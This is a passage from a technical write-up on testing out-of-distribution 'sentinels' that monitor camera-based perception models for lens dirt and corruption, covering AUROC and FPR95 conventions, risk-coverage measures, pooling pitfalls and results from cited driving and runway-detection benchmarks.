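Suppose a sentinel recognises dirt perfectly and raises an alarm on all 1,000 corrupted frames in the example. The detector is wrong on 240 of them, so 760 of the alarms reject correct answers. If a more robust detector were wrong on only 90, the same alarms would reject 910 correct answers, but the sentinel's score for recognising dirt would be the same. BEVFusion with clean lidar may be close to this more robust detector, since it loses only 4% of its mAP when the cameras are soiled.

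If the error curve is this flat, a tester can increase the severity of the corruption until the model starts to fail, or accept that this kind of dirt rarely calls for an alarm. The error count also limits the safety gain from any sentinel to 24% on the 1,000 corrupted frames.

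## Measuring whether the sentinel notices the corruption

The tester can use the same paired frames to measure both the model's errors and the sentinel's response to dirt. The tester scores both copies of every frame with the sentinel and needs no label except which copy is dirty. This tests only the weakest of the three claims, that the sentinel detects the corruption. A separate test is needed to determine whether the model misjudges the flagged frames.

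### Separate images for fitting, tuning and testing

The test has four steps:

1. Fit the sentinel on the monitored model's training images.
2. Choose its settings, such as the network layer it reads, on a small validation set.
3. Set the threshold τ on new clean images, for example so that 5% of them set off an alarm.
4. Freeze everything, then score a fresh set of clean frames and their corrupted copies.

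Testing the sentinel on images already used to train or tune it makes it look better than it is. A nearest-neighbour sentinel, for example, gives every stored training image a distance of 0, so clean training images look far more familiar than clean images from the road. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 OOD detection methods on photographs, sets aside validation images for tuning because earlier studies had chosen settings on the test images. Its validation images of unfamiliar objects also come from different classes than the test images. The equivalent for dirt is to tune on one corruption, such as blur, and test on others.

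### Two rates called FPR95

Papers usually report AUROC together with FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, but they differ in which images they count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count the out-of-distribution images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of normal images that set off an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the abnormal ones. Keser and colleagues, whose driving benchmark appears below, count the normal images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of abnormal images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of the normal ones.

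The two rates can be far apart. Suppose a test set has 100 clean and 100 dirty frames. Ninety of the dirty frames score higher than every clean one, and the other ten have so little dirt that their scores are distributed like those of clean frames. The AUROC is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

| | Threshold catches 95% of dirty frames | Threshold accepts 95% of clean frames |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty frames that pass | 5% | 9.5% |
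| Clean frames that set off an alarm | 50% | 5% |
| "FPR95" | 50% | 9.5% |

A threshold that flags 95 dirty frames has to flag five of the ten lightly dirty ones, and it also flags half of the clean frames.

The right-hand column is closer to how a vehicle works, because developers set τ on clean images without knowing what dirt the camera will encounter. In the left-hand column, the dirty images determine the threshold, so each corruption has its own threshold. A tester can report both, but should label the left-hand column "false alarms at 95% detection" and the right-hand column "missed dirt at 5% false alarms".

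Even a 5% false-alarm limit is lenient, because at ten frames a second it allows a false alarm every two seconds on average. A limit of 0.1% would be more realistic, but estimating it takes many thousands of clean frames, since 0.1% of a 500-frame set is only half a frame.

### Averages over severity and area

If a tester pools dirty frames of several severities and compares them all with the same clean frames, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

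AUROC = Σₛ (nₛ / N) · AUROCₛ

Here nₛ is the number of dirty frames at severity s, and N is the total across all severities. Suppose a sentinel's AUROC is 0.55, 0.70, 0.90, 0.99 and 1.00 at five severity levels, with equally many frames at each. The pooled value is 0.83, but a tester who leaves out the lightest level gets 0.90 from the same sentinel. As with error rates, the average also does not show how AUROC changes with severity, since a sentinel that scores 0.83 at every level would have the same pooled value.

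A better report gives the share of frames detected at one fixed τ, with a separate row for each corruption, severity and covered area. A single average can hide large differences between these cases. For example, Ma and colleagues' surveillance monitor caught most covers within its declared scope and almost none outside it. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes image-quality scores because one number doesn't give the type of damage, its severity, the part of the picture affected or the risk to perception.

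AUROC also doesn't show why a sentinel fails. It compares randomly chosen clean and dirty frames, which usually show different scenes. Suppose clean frames have scores spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the scene, and a small patch of mud adds 0.02 to each. AUROC is about 0.52, barely better than chance, although the mud raised the score of every frame. The tester should therefore also report the difference within each pair, s(x′ᵢ) − s(xᵢ). If the differences are near zero, the sentinel doesn't respond to the mud and needs other features. If they are small but consistent, the sentinel does respond, but scores vary much more between scenes than they change with the mud. Comparing each frame with recent frames from the same camera might then make the change detectable.

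### Differences other than the dirt

A sentinel can separate two sets of images by anything that differs between them. Clean and dirty images from different datasets also differ in camera, city, season, resolution and file format, so a sentinel that responds to the difference in camera will get an excellent score for detecting dirt. Zhang and colleagues excluded two once-popular test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because obvious artifacts in their images made detection trivial.

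Comparing clean and degraded versions of the same frame removes most differences other than the corruption. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of driving clips, provides such aligned pairs and lists OOD detection among its uses. But the generator can also leave traces when it resizes, blends and saves a frame. To check for these, the tester can apply a sham corruption by running the generator with no dirt (a = 1 and b = 0 everywhere), saving the output as usual, and comparing the sentinel's scores on these images with its scores on the original files. AUROC should be 0.5. If it is clearly higher, the sentinel is responding to the processing, and the tester should pass the clean copies through the same steps.

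### Dirt of the wrong colour

A sentinel's ability to detect a mark can depend on the mark's colour. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images containing ink, colour charts or small squares. Most methods did better when the mark resembled what the monitored model was trained to look at. For a network that classifies reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

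A controlled experiment on chest X-rays supports this explanation. The monitored network was trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the researchers added squares covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, with AUROC falling by 6.3% on average from the brightest squares to the darkest. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks. With these networks, AUROC fell by 4.3% from the darkest squares to the brightest. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the features the networks had learned to use.

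Methods that use a network's internal features lost 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on average when the mark had a dissimilar colour, while methods that use its output lost 1.5. This is probably because colour tends to lie along directions in which the training images already vary a lot, and methods such as the Mahalanobis score give those directions little weight.

Nobody should carry these figures over to cars, but the method transfers easily. Street scenes vary greatly in brightness, so a dark patch of mud may well be harder to detect than a pale one of the same size, and a test with only one colour of mud can't show this. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the same colour charts while keeping their shape and texture. A mud generator can do the same by changing one setting. They also restricted the test to charts covering less than 10% of the image, because larger ones were easy to detect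 in any colour. Colour therefore matters most for small patches. (Their tables report each method at its best settings, so a sentinel that developers must tune in advance may do worse.)

### Foundation models on driving images

Keser and colleagues' study of foundation models, which they published at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2025, applies much of this protocol to driving. They fitted each sentinel on the training images of Cityscapes and used its validation images as the clean set. The abnormal images came from several sources:

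- Foggy Cityscapes, with synthetic fog at several densities
- Bravo, a family of altered Cityscapes images with synthetic raindrops on the lens, lens flare or inserted objects
- Lost and Found, with real obstacles such as lost cargo on German roads
- ACDC, with real fog, night, rain and snow
- the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD) and SegmentMeIfYouCan, which combine new objects with new surroundings

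The tests covered 19 networks from four families of foundation models. The table gives the share of abnormal images that passed when the threshold accepted 95% of clean ones. In all three columns, a normalizing flow scored the features.

| Condition | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |
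| Synthetic raindrops on the lens | 0% | 4% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 28% |

The columns show the SwinB, RN50x64 and ViT-G/14 versions. Severity matters as much as the choice of network. Pooling equal numbers of light and dense fog images would give Grounding DINO a miss rate of 18%, which doesn't reflect its miss rate in either light or dense fog.

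The researchers ran seven established methods as baselines on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Six of them missed between 80% and 99% of the images with raindrops or dense fog. The seventh, GradNorm, missed none of the raindrop images and 6% of the foggy ones. Autoencoders trained on Cityscapes also did poorly. Scores computed from their codes reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.63 on raindrops.

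The paper's results on changes in appearance only partly support its claim that foundation models are clearly superior. With the same ResNet-50 design and the same flow, features from ordinary ImageNet training missed 25% of the densely foggy images and 12% of those with raindrops, while CLIP's features missed 53% and 16%. CLIP did better on unfamiliar objects, but a sentinel for dirty lenses has to detect changes in appearance.

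None of these datasets contains mud or a blocked lens. The inserted objects come closest in one respect, since they change only part of the frame. GradNorm did well on raindrops but scored 0.45 on the inserted objects, slightly worse than chance, so a sentinel's result on raindrops is weak evidence of how it will handle a single patch of mud. A flow on Grounding DINO features scored 0.99 on the inserted objects, while a Gaussian mixture on the same features scored 0.76. Traces of the software that painted the objects in may account for some of that 0.99, because the same sentinel scored 0.95 on the real obstacles of Lost and Found.

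The study also shows the value of a matched clean set. Every adverse-weather picture in ACDC has a partner taken at the same place in clear weather. According to the preprint's appendix, Keser and colleagues fitted the sentinels for this test on ACDC's clear-weather pictures and used others like them as the clean set. The published version instead reports the Cityscapes set-up, under which a sentinel could have scored well just by recognising ACDC's camera. IDD has no such partner images. The researchers compared it with Cityscapes, and most sentinels missed almost nothing. They attribute this to the size of the combined shift, but different roads and cameras would produce the same result, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

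Their final experiment tests whether the score is useful to another network. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ranked the IDD images with the Grounding DINO sentinel, and kept only the most familiar ones. The table gives mean IoU in percent.

| IDD images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
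| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

All three networks do better on familiar images, so the score has some connection with their errors, though it looks modest. Discarding three-quarters of the images improves ResNet-50 by only 5.8 points, and mean accuracy, a second measure, fell slightly at the last step for two of the networks. The experiment also ranks images without using an alarm threshold. At the threshold from the earlier tests, this sentinel rejected almost every IDD image, which in a car would have left the segmentation network with almost no images to process.

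### Tests with contaminated lenses

*On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (Johannes Kepler University Linz, Asilomar conference, October 2024) tested then-current detectors on sensor degradation, lens contamination, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in all of them. Even changes to single pixels, which imitate the ageing of an image sensor, noticeably affected performance.

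Because of the single-pixel result, a test should include a few dead pixels as a harmless change that ought not to set off an alarm. In a frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, one pixel is less than a two-millionth of the picture and can't hide a cyclist. But if a dead pixel raises a sentinel's score, it does so in every frame from then on, and a threshold that gave 5% false alarms when the camera was new may give many more after the pixel dies.

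The study is two years old, and newer benchmarks have mostly tested other things. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. It tested three weather effects and four adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network, but not soiling. Distance-based detectors did best, followed closely by density-based ones, while detectors that rebuild the image were less reliable.

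The result on distance doesn't hold everywhere. Keser and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline, also a distance method, got an AUROC of 0.42 on raindrops, though it might have done better with features from another network. A developer choosing a sentinel for dirty cameras can't rely on either ranking and has to test the candidates on dirty-camera images.

### Whether dirt should set off an alarm

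All the tests above that use dirty, foggy or rainy images count an alarm on one as correct, but much of the research on OOD detection counts it as a mistake.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) set out this second view, and Zhang and colleagues built it into OpenOOD v1.5. In their full-spectrum test, the sentinel should raise an alarm only on objects of unknown classes. It should accept both ordinary and altered photographs of known classes, including 10,000 images from ImageNet-C. The argument is that a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the classifier should label it as one.

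A sentinel can do well under one rule and badly under the other. Suppose a test has equal numbers of clean images, dirty images and images of new classes. Sentinel A scores the dirty images highest, then the new classes, then the clean images. Sentinel B scores the new classes highest and doesn't distinguish dirty from clean.

| AUROC | Sentinel A | Sentinel B |
|---|---|---|
| New classes against clean images | 1.0 | 1.0 |
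| Dirty against clean images (soiling test) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| New classes against clean and dirty images (full-spectrum test) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The usual benchmark, in the first row, doesn't distinguish them. These are invented extremes, but real detectors of new classes do struggle with altered images. Zhang and colleagues found the full-spectrum test a significant challenge for all current methods. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that some detectors fall to an AUROC of around 0.5 when known and unknown classes undergo the same shift, such as a change in weather.

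Researchers now test overlapping sets of methods under both rules. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the full-spectrum test. Among the similar methods it compares, a variant of ASH, which prunes a network's features, does best. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) runs detectors from OpenOOD on altered images and counts an alarm as correct. A full-spectrum ranking is a poor basis for choosing a dirt sentinel because it favors detectors that ignore dirt.

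The argument for accepting altered images is that engineers train the monitored model on varied images so that it can cope with rain and dust. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a model that handles mild changes is preferable, for many applications, to a sentinel that reports them. If the model still finds every cyclist through a dusty lens, the sentinel's alarm rejects a correct answer, and a car that stops for every dusty lens is of little use.

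Altered images can cause errors. In Anthony and colleagues' skin-lesion test, the classifier's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink, although the ink didn't change the diagnosis. A dirty lens, unlike fog, can also be cleaned, so an alarm that switches on a washer may be worthwhile even before the model makes a mistake.

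The argument about the blurry dog also assumes that the picture still contains enough information to recognise the dog, which is true of dust but not of a thick patch of mud over the animal. Under Zhang and colleagues' own formal definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of it lies where the training distribution has almost no probability. If no training image was taken through a muddy lens, muddy images could meet that definition, yet the benchmark would count them as in-distribution because the dog belongs to a known class.

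For a sentinel that guards a camera, it is better to flag heavy dirt, but whether to flag light dirt is open to dispute. Alarms for dirt and for unfamiliar objects also call for different responses, since a washer can remove mud but can't help with an unknown animal on the road. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes detectors that distinguish between kinds of shift for this reason. A sentinel with separate scores for dirt and unfamiliar objects could be tested on both, using the matching score for each.

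## Testing whether alarms fall on the model's errors

To learn whether alarms fall on errors, a tester needs to know, for every frame, whether the model got it wrong and whether the sentinel raised an alarm. This information is easy to collect, but it is also easy to combine in a way that makes a sentinel that only detects dirt appear to detect errors.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

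As before, e(x) is 1 if the model is wrong on frame x and 0 if it is right. Let m(x) be 1 if the sentinel raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. Over n frames, the three measures from the outcome table are

- safety gain: SG = (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ) · m(xᵢ)
- residual hazard: RH = (1/n) Σ e(xᵢ) · (1 − m(xᵢ))
- availability cost: AC = (1/n) Σ (1 − e(xᵢ)) · m(xᵢ)

Safety gain (SG) and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate E, so a worse model leaves more room for a high safety gain. When E differs between conditions, the tester should therefore compare SG/E, the alarm rate on frames the model gets wrong, and AC/(1 − E), the alarm rate on frames it gets right. Even a sentinel that rejected a share r of all frames at random would have a safety gain of rE, so alarms pick out errors better than chance only if SG/E is higher than AC/(1 − E).

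These are simplified versions of measures that *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), a companion to the paper on model scope, defines by what happens after a prediction. Let S be the safety and M the mission progress that result from the prediction. Safety gain is the average of S with the monitor minus S without it, residual hazard is S with a perfect model minus S with the monitored one, and availability cost is the loss in M. These fuller definitions can give more weight to worse errors, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit rather than reading a limit of 30 as 20. The simplified versions count each as one error. Safety gain can also be negative if false alarms trigger a dangerous fallback. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor for a driving system.

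One of the paper's experiments shows why the division by E matters. The researchers trained a small classifier on CIFAR10, changed the brightness of the test images, and fitted two monitors. One looked for outliers in the classifier's features, and the other in the features of a separate autoencoder. The last two columns below are calculated from the published measures.

| Monitor reads | SG | RH | AC | Alarm rate, wrong images | Alarm rate, right images |
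|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's features | 7.4% | 25.1% | 15.4% | 23% | 23% |
| Autoencoder's features | 18.4% | 14.0% | 30.4% | 57% | 45% |

The first monitor has a safety gain of 7.4%, but it rejects right and wrong answers equally often. The second rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. However, if the test set mixes original and altered images, a monitor can produce that difference just by detecting the altered ones.

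### Risk against coverage

The three measures describe a sentinel at one threshold. Researchers in selective classification, the study of models that may decline to answer, compare scores over all thresholds with a risk-coverage curve. The tester accepts frames one at a time, starting with the one that has the lowest score. Coverage is the share of frames accepted so far, and selective risk is the share of those that the model gets wrong. The six invented frames from the beginning give this curve:

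| Frame added | Model | Coverage | Selective risk | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | wrong | 2/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | right | 3/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | right | 4/6 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 2 | wrong | 5/6 | 2/5 | 2/6 |
| 1 | right | 1 | 1/3 | 2/6 |

With a good sentinel, selective risk stays near zero until coverage is high, because the frames the model gets wrong come last. Here it jumps at the second frame. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk. It is 0.30 here, and lower is better.

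*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors with the most confident scores. An error accepted early makes up a large share of the few frames accepted so far. In a set of 1,000 frames, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area as one in 500th place. On CIFAR10, AURC ranked one method above another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking of its errors. A few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images caused the reversal.

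Their replacement divides by all frames instead of the accepted ones. They call the result generalised risk, and when every error counts as 1 it is the same as residual hazard. The area under this curve is the AUGRC. If p is the model's accuracy and AUROC is the probability that a wrong frame scores higher than a right one, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)²

For the six frames, p is 2/3 and AUROC is 0.5, so AUGRC is 1/6. A random score would get the same, and a perfect ranking would get 1/18.

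If every sentinel monitors the same model on the same images, p in the formula is fixed, and AUGRC ranks the sentinels exactly as AUROC does. AUGRC becomes useful when a method also changes the model, as dropout does, because a tester then has to weigh fewer errors against better detection of the remaining ones. None of these area measures corrects for a badly chosen mix of images.

### How pooling clean and dirty frames deceives

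In the earlier example of 1,000 frame pairs, the model makes errors on 8% of the clean copies and 24% of the corrupted ones. Suppose a sentinel raises an alarm on 5% of the clean frames and 90% of the corrupted ones, chosen at random within each group. Its alarms respond to dirt but give no information about which frames within either group the model gets wrong.

| | Clean | Corrupted | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
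| Frames | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong frames | 80 | 240 | 320 |
| Alarms | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Alarms on wrong frames | 4 | 216 | 220 |
| Alarm rate, wrong frames | 5% | 90% | 69% |
| Alarm rate, right frames | 5% | 90% | 43% |

Within each group, the model is equally likely to be wrong with or without an alarm. Dirt raises both the error rate and the alarm rate, so errors and alarms are correlated in the pooled set. In the pooled column, the model is wrong on 220 of the 950 frames with an alarm (23%) and on 100 of the 1,050 others (9.5%). From these figures alone, the sentinel seems to catch 69% of all errors, and a tester could report that errors are more than twice as likely on frames with an alarm.

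Summary scores can mislead in the same way. A sentinel that separated clean from corrupted frames perfectly, but gave no other information, would get an AUROC of 0.65 for detecting errors. Its AUGRC would be 0.060, compared with 0.080 for a random score.

The pooled result also depends on the tester's choice of mix. A paired test makes half of the frames dirty, which no car would experience. If a share π of frames is dirty, the share of errors that set off an alarm is

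[(1 − π) · 0.08 · 0.05 + π · 0.24 · 0.90] / [(1 − π) · 0.08 + π · 0.24]

| Share of dirty frames | Errors that set off an alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% |

Suppose the sentinel, the model and the dirt stay the same, but 1% of frames are dirty. In a drive of 100,000 frames, the model then makes 8,160 errors, 7,920 of them on clean frames. The sentinel catches 612 of the errors and rejects 5,238 correct answers. The model is wrong on 10.5% of the frames with an alarm and 8.0% of the rest.

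A tester should therefore report the error rate and both alarm rates separately for each corruption and severity, with clean frames as their own group. The tester should then compute totals, weighting each group by how often it occurs in operation. If nobody knows how often lenses get dirty, the tester can give the total for several plausible frequencies, as in the table.

Of the 240 corrupted frames the model got wrong, it also got the clean versions of 60 wrong. A sentinel built to detect harmful dirt should be judged mainly on the other 180, but one meant to detect errors should be judged on all 240.

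### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Some earlier studies reported how well a score detects unusual images and how well it detects errors, but treated these as separate problems. Guérin and colleagues gave the first full argument that detecting unusual images is only a proxy for detecting errors, and then tested how good a proxy it is.

The experiments paired each of three collections of small images with nine out-of-distribution sets. The collections were CIFAR10, the similar but 100-class CIFAR100, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. Of the nine sets, three contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies, and three contained adversarial attacks. Testing each pairing with two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

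In their first experiment, the researchers simulated a perfect sentinel, one that raises an alarm on every out-of-distribution image and on no others. They could do this because they knew which set each image came from. Then they counted how many of the network's errors the sentinel caught. For unknown classes, every alarm was justified, but in the median scenario the sentinel still missed more than 7% of the errors, because the network also misclassifies ordinary images. On altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

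They report that the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR10 falls from 93.7% to 55.2% when the images are made three times as bright. By a rough calculation, if equal numbers of original and brightened images were tested, a detector that flagged exactly the brightened ones would catch 88% of the ResNet's errors, but 55% of its alarms would reject correct answers. If only 1% of the images were brightened, even this perfect detector would catch 6.7% of the errors.

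The second experiment compared six real sentinels: the Mahalanobis distance, a box-abstraction monitor called Outside-the-Box, the softmax and energy scores, and versions of those two scores with ReAct, which clips the network's largest feature values. Guérin and colleagues compared every pair across the 54 scenarios with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method consistently beats another. The rankings changed depending on whether the sentinels were supposed to detect OOD images or the model's errors. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, which was not apparent from the OOD results. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when errors were the target.

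These comparisons have three weaknesses. The 54 scenarios share three image collections and two networks, so they aren't independent, and the test probably overstates how certain the rankings are. The researchers gave each score the threshold with the best F1, which a developer can't find without labelled examples of what the sentinel should reject. They also counted errors over ordinary and out-of-distribution images together, so even with errors as the target, a sentinel could still raise its score by telling the two sets apart.

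They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to leave out the training images that the finished network gets wrong when fitting a sentinel. Developers normally use all the training images. Leaving out the errors raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while its average precision stayed at 68%. Dario and colleagues fitted their box-abstraction monitor this way.

### Later answers to the argument

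Some researchers treat the model's errors as what a monitor should detect. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whichever distribution the images come from.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) counts an input as within the model's scope if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that the network's output has been shown to depend on. Otherwise the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. Under this rule, a correct answer reached without those features should also trigger an alarm, so comparing answers with labels would not be enough to grade the monitor.

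*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues instead that common sentinels don't properly detect unusual images. They measure whether an image's features are unfamiliar or the model's output is undecided, and neither is the same as the image coming from another distribution. The researchers trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

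Output scores also fail on some ordinary images. When an ImageNet photograph shows several objects, a network splits its confidence between labels, even though the photograph comes from the same source as the training data. Output scores separate such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of about 0.6. This is a defect for OOD detection but could be an advantage for error detection, since a network is more likely to choose the wrong label when its confidence is split. The paper evaluates scores by how well they recognise unusual images, so it does not show whether this behaviour helps detect errors.

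### Benchmarks that count failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, had already tested both kinds of score on errors. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, combines methods from OOD detection, selective classification and related fields. Its test conditions include the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for two scores computed from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

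| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, unaltered | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR10, corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR10, with unknown classes | 208 | 185 |
| CIFAR100, unaltered | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR100, corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR100, with unknown classes | 255 | 222 |

The unknown classes come from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. The Mahalanobis distance does better when the test includes unknown classes, as tests of OOD detectors usually do, but the simple softmax score does better on unaltered and corrupted images of known classes. Jaeger and colleagues found this pattern widely across changes that leave the label intact, and none of the published methods they tested beat the softmax baselines over the full range of conditions. The corrupted rows are the relevant ones for a dirty lens.

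Traub and colleagues later re-ranked the benchmark's methods with AUGRC, and the top three out of 13 changed on five of the six datasets, so small differences in AURC shouldn't decide which sentinel to buy. Rounding can also weaken error detection, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1 and erases the differences between them. With the vision transformer on CIFAR10, this lowered the score's AUROC for errors from 94.9% to 85.9%, and 16-bit arithmetic lowered it to 69.3%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Developers of in-car systems should check for this problem, since they may run networks at reduced precision to save time.

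The softmax result comes from classifiers, but the experiment on runway images tests sentinels with an object detector, which outputs no score for an object it misses.

### Alarms on wrong and right runway images

Dario and colleagues published safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost for 2,212 ordinary test images and for each of 15 corrupted versions of those images, none of which simulates dirt or occlusion. Both alarm rates can be calculated from these figures for every condition, and all the rates in the table below were calculated this way. The "input monitor" is their check on brightness and three other image properties, and the "feature monitor" is the box abstraction on the detector's logits. The numbers 1 to 3 give the severity of the corruption.

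| Condition | Images wrong | Input monitor: wrong | Input monitor: right | Feature monitor: wrong | Feature monitor: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 20.2% | 20.3% | 18.8% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Brightness 1 | 28.1% | 84.7% | 79.6% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Brightness 2 | 45.1% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 28.4% | 16.4% |
| Brightness 3 | 60.5% | 100% | 100% | 33.7% | 24.8% |
| Defocus blur 1 | 24.6% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 22.4% | 10.9% |
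| Defocus blur 2 | 42.1% | 100% | 100% | 22.3% | 20.0% |
| Defocus blur 3 | 61.6% | 100% | 100% | 21.1% | 40.1% |
| Fog 1 | 24.2% | 36.8% | 41.0% | 20.7% | 10.0% |
| Fog 2 | 26.1% | 76.2% | 79.4% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Fog 3 | 29.3% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 27.3% | 12.7% |
| Frosted blur 1 | 27.2% | 19.1% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Frosted blur 2 | 38.6% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 16.1% | 17.6% |
| Frosted blur 3 | 40.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
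| Gaussian noise 1 | 31.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 60.0% | 100% | 100% | 6.2% | 36.5% |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 5.8% | 46.2% |

In every row, the input monitor rejects images the model gets wrong at about the same rate as images the model gets right. On ordinary images, the rates are 20.3% and 18.8%. The rate for wrong predictions exceeds the rate for right ones by at most 5.1 percentage points, under mild brightening, and is lower in six conditions. Under medium frosted blur, the monitor rejects 19.4% of all images and achieves a safety gain of 6.0%, whereas rejecting the same number at random would have achieved 7.5%.

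Residual hazard can be misleading, as the results for mild Gaussian noise show. The input monitor's published residual hazard is 0.000, the best possible value, but the monitor rejects essentially every image, including nearly all of the 68% that the detector gets right. It responds to the noise rather than to the detector's errors. Dario and colleagues present the strong safety gains on corrupted images as evidence that the monitor rejects such images effectively, which is true, and they note the loss of availability.

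Pooling these sets creates the same illusion as in the invented example. Suppose half the images were ordinary and the other half came in equal parts from the 15 corrupted sets. The input monitor would raise an alarm on 62% of the images the model gets wrong and 41% of those it gets right. This 21-point gap is about four times the monitor's largest advantage in any single row. If 1% of images were corrupted, the rates would be 21.6% and 19.2%.

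Pooling the results hides how much the feature monitor's performance varies with the type of corruption. Over all 15 corrupted sets, it raises an alarm on 19.0% of the images the model gets wrong and 17.4% of those it gets right, so the two rates are nearly equal. Under fog and mild brightening, it flags wrong images about twice as often as right ones, roughly as it does on ordinary images (19.8% against 8.3%). Under noise, it flags right images more often than wrong ones. At medium noise it rejects 6.2% of the wrong images and 36.5% of the right ones, so an operator who trusted its alarms would throw away mostly good detections.

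The reversal likely arises because the monitor has no logits to check when the detector misses a runway, though this is an inference. Noise makes the logits of correct detections more unusual, so more correct images set off an alarm, while images in which the detector finds nothing presumably set off none. The detector's results on ordinary images suggest that such empty images are common. Its recall of 0.781 means about 484 missed runways, and its precision of 0.869 means about 260 false boxes. Even if each false box fell in a different image with a missed runway, about 224 of the 484 images would contain no box. This estimate is rough, because 484 is slightly more than the 447 images counted as wrong in the monitor tables. The share may well be higher under heavy noise, but Dario and colleagues do not report misses and false boxes for each corruption.

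The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. The 2,212 images show only 79 runways, about 28 images of each, and the published tables contain no confidence intervals. If images of the same runway had a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example with driving scenes, chance could easily explain the input monitor's six-point deficit under medium frosted blur, but the feature monitor's 30-point reversal under medium noise would still be far too large to be chance.

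### The case for rejecting unusual images anyway

An alarm that knows only about the condition can still be worth having. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs H and rejecting a right one costs A. If an alarm can't tell individual frames apart, the choice is between accepting all frames in a condition and rejecting all of them. Rejecting them is cheaper when the error rate E satisfies

E > A / (A + H)

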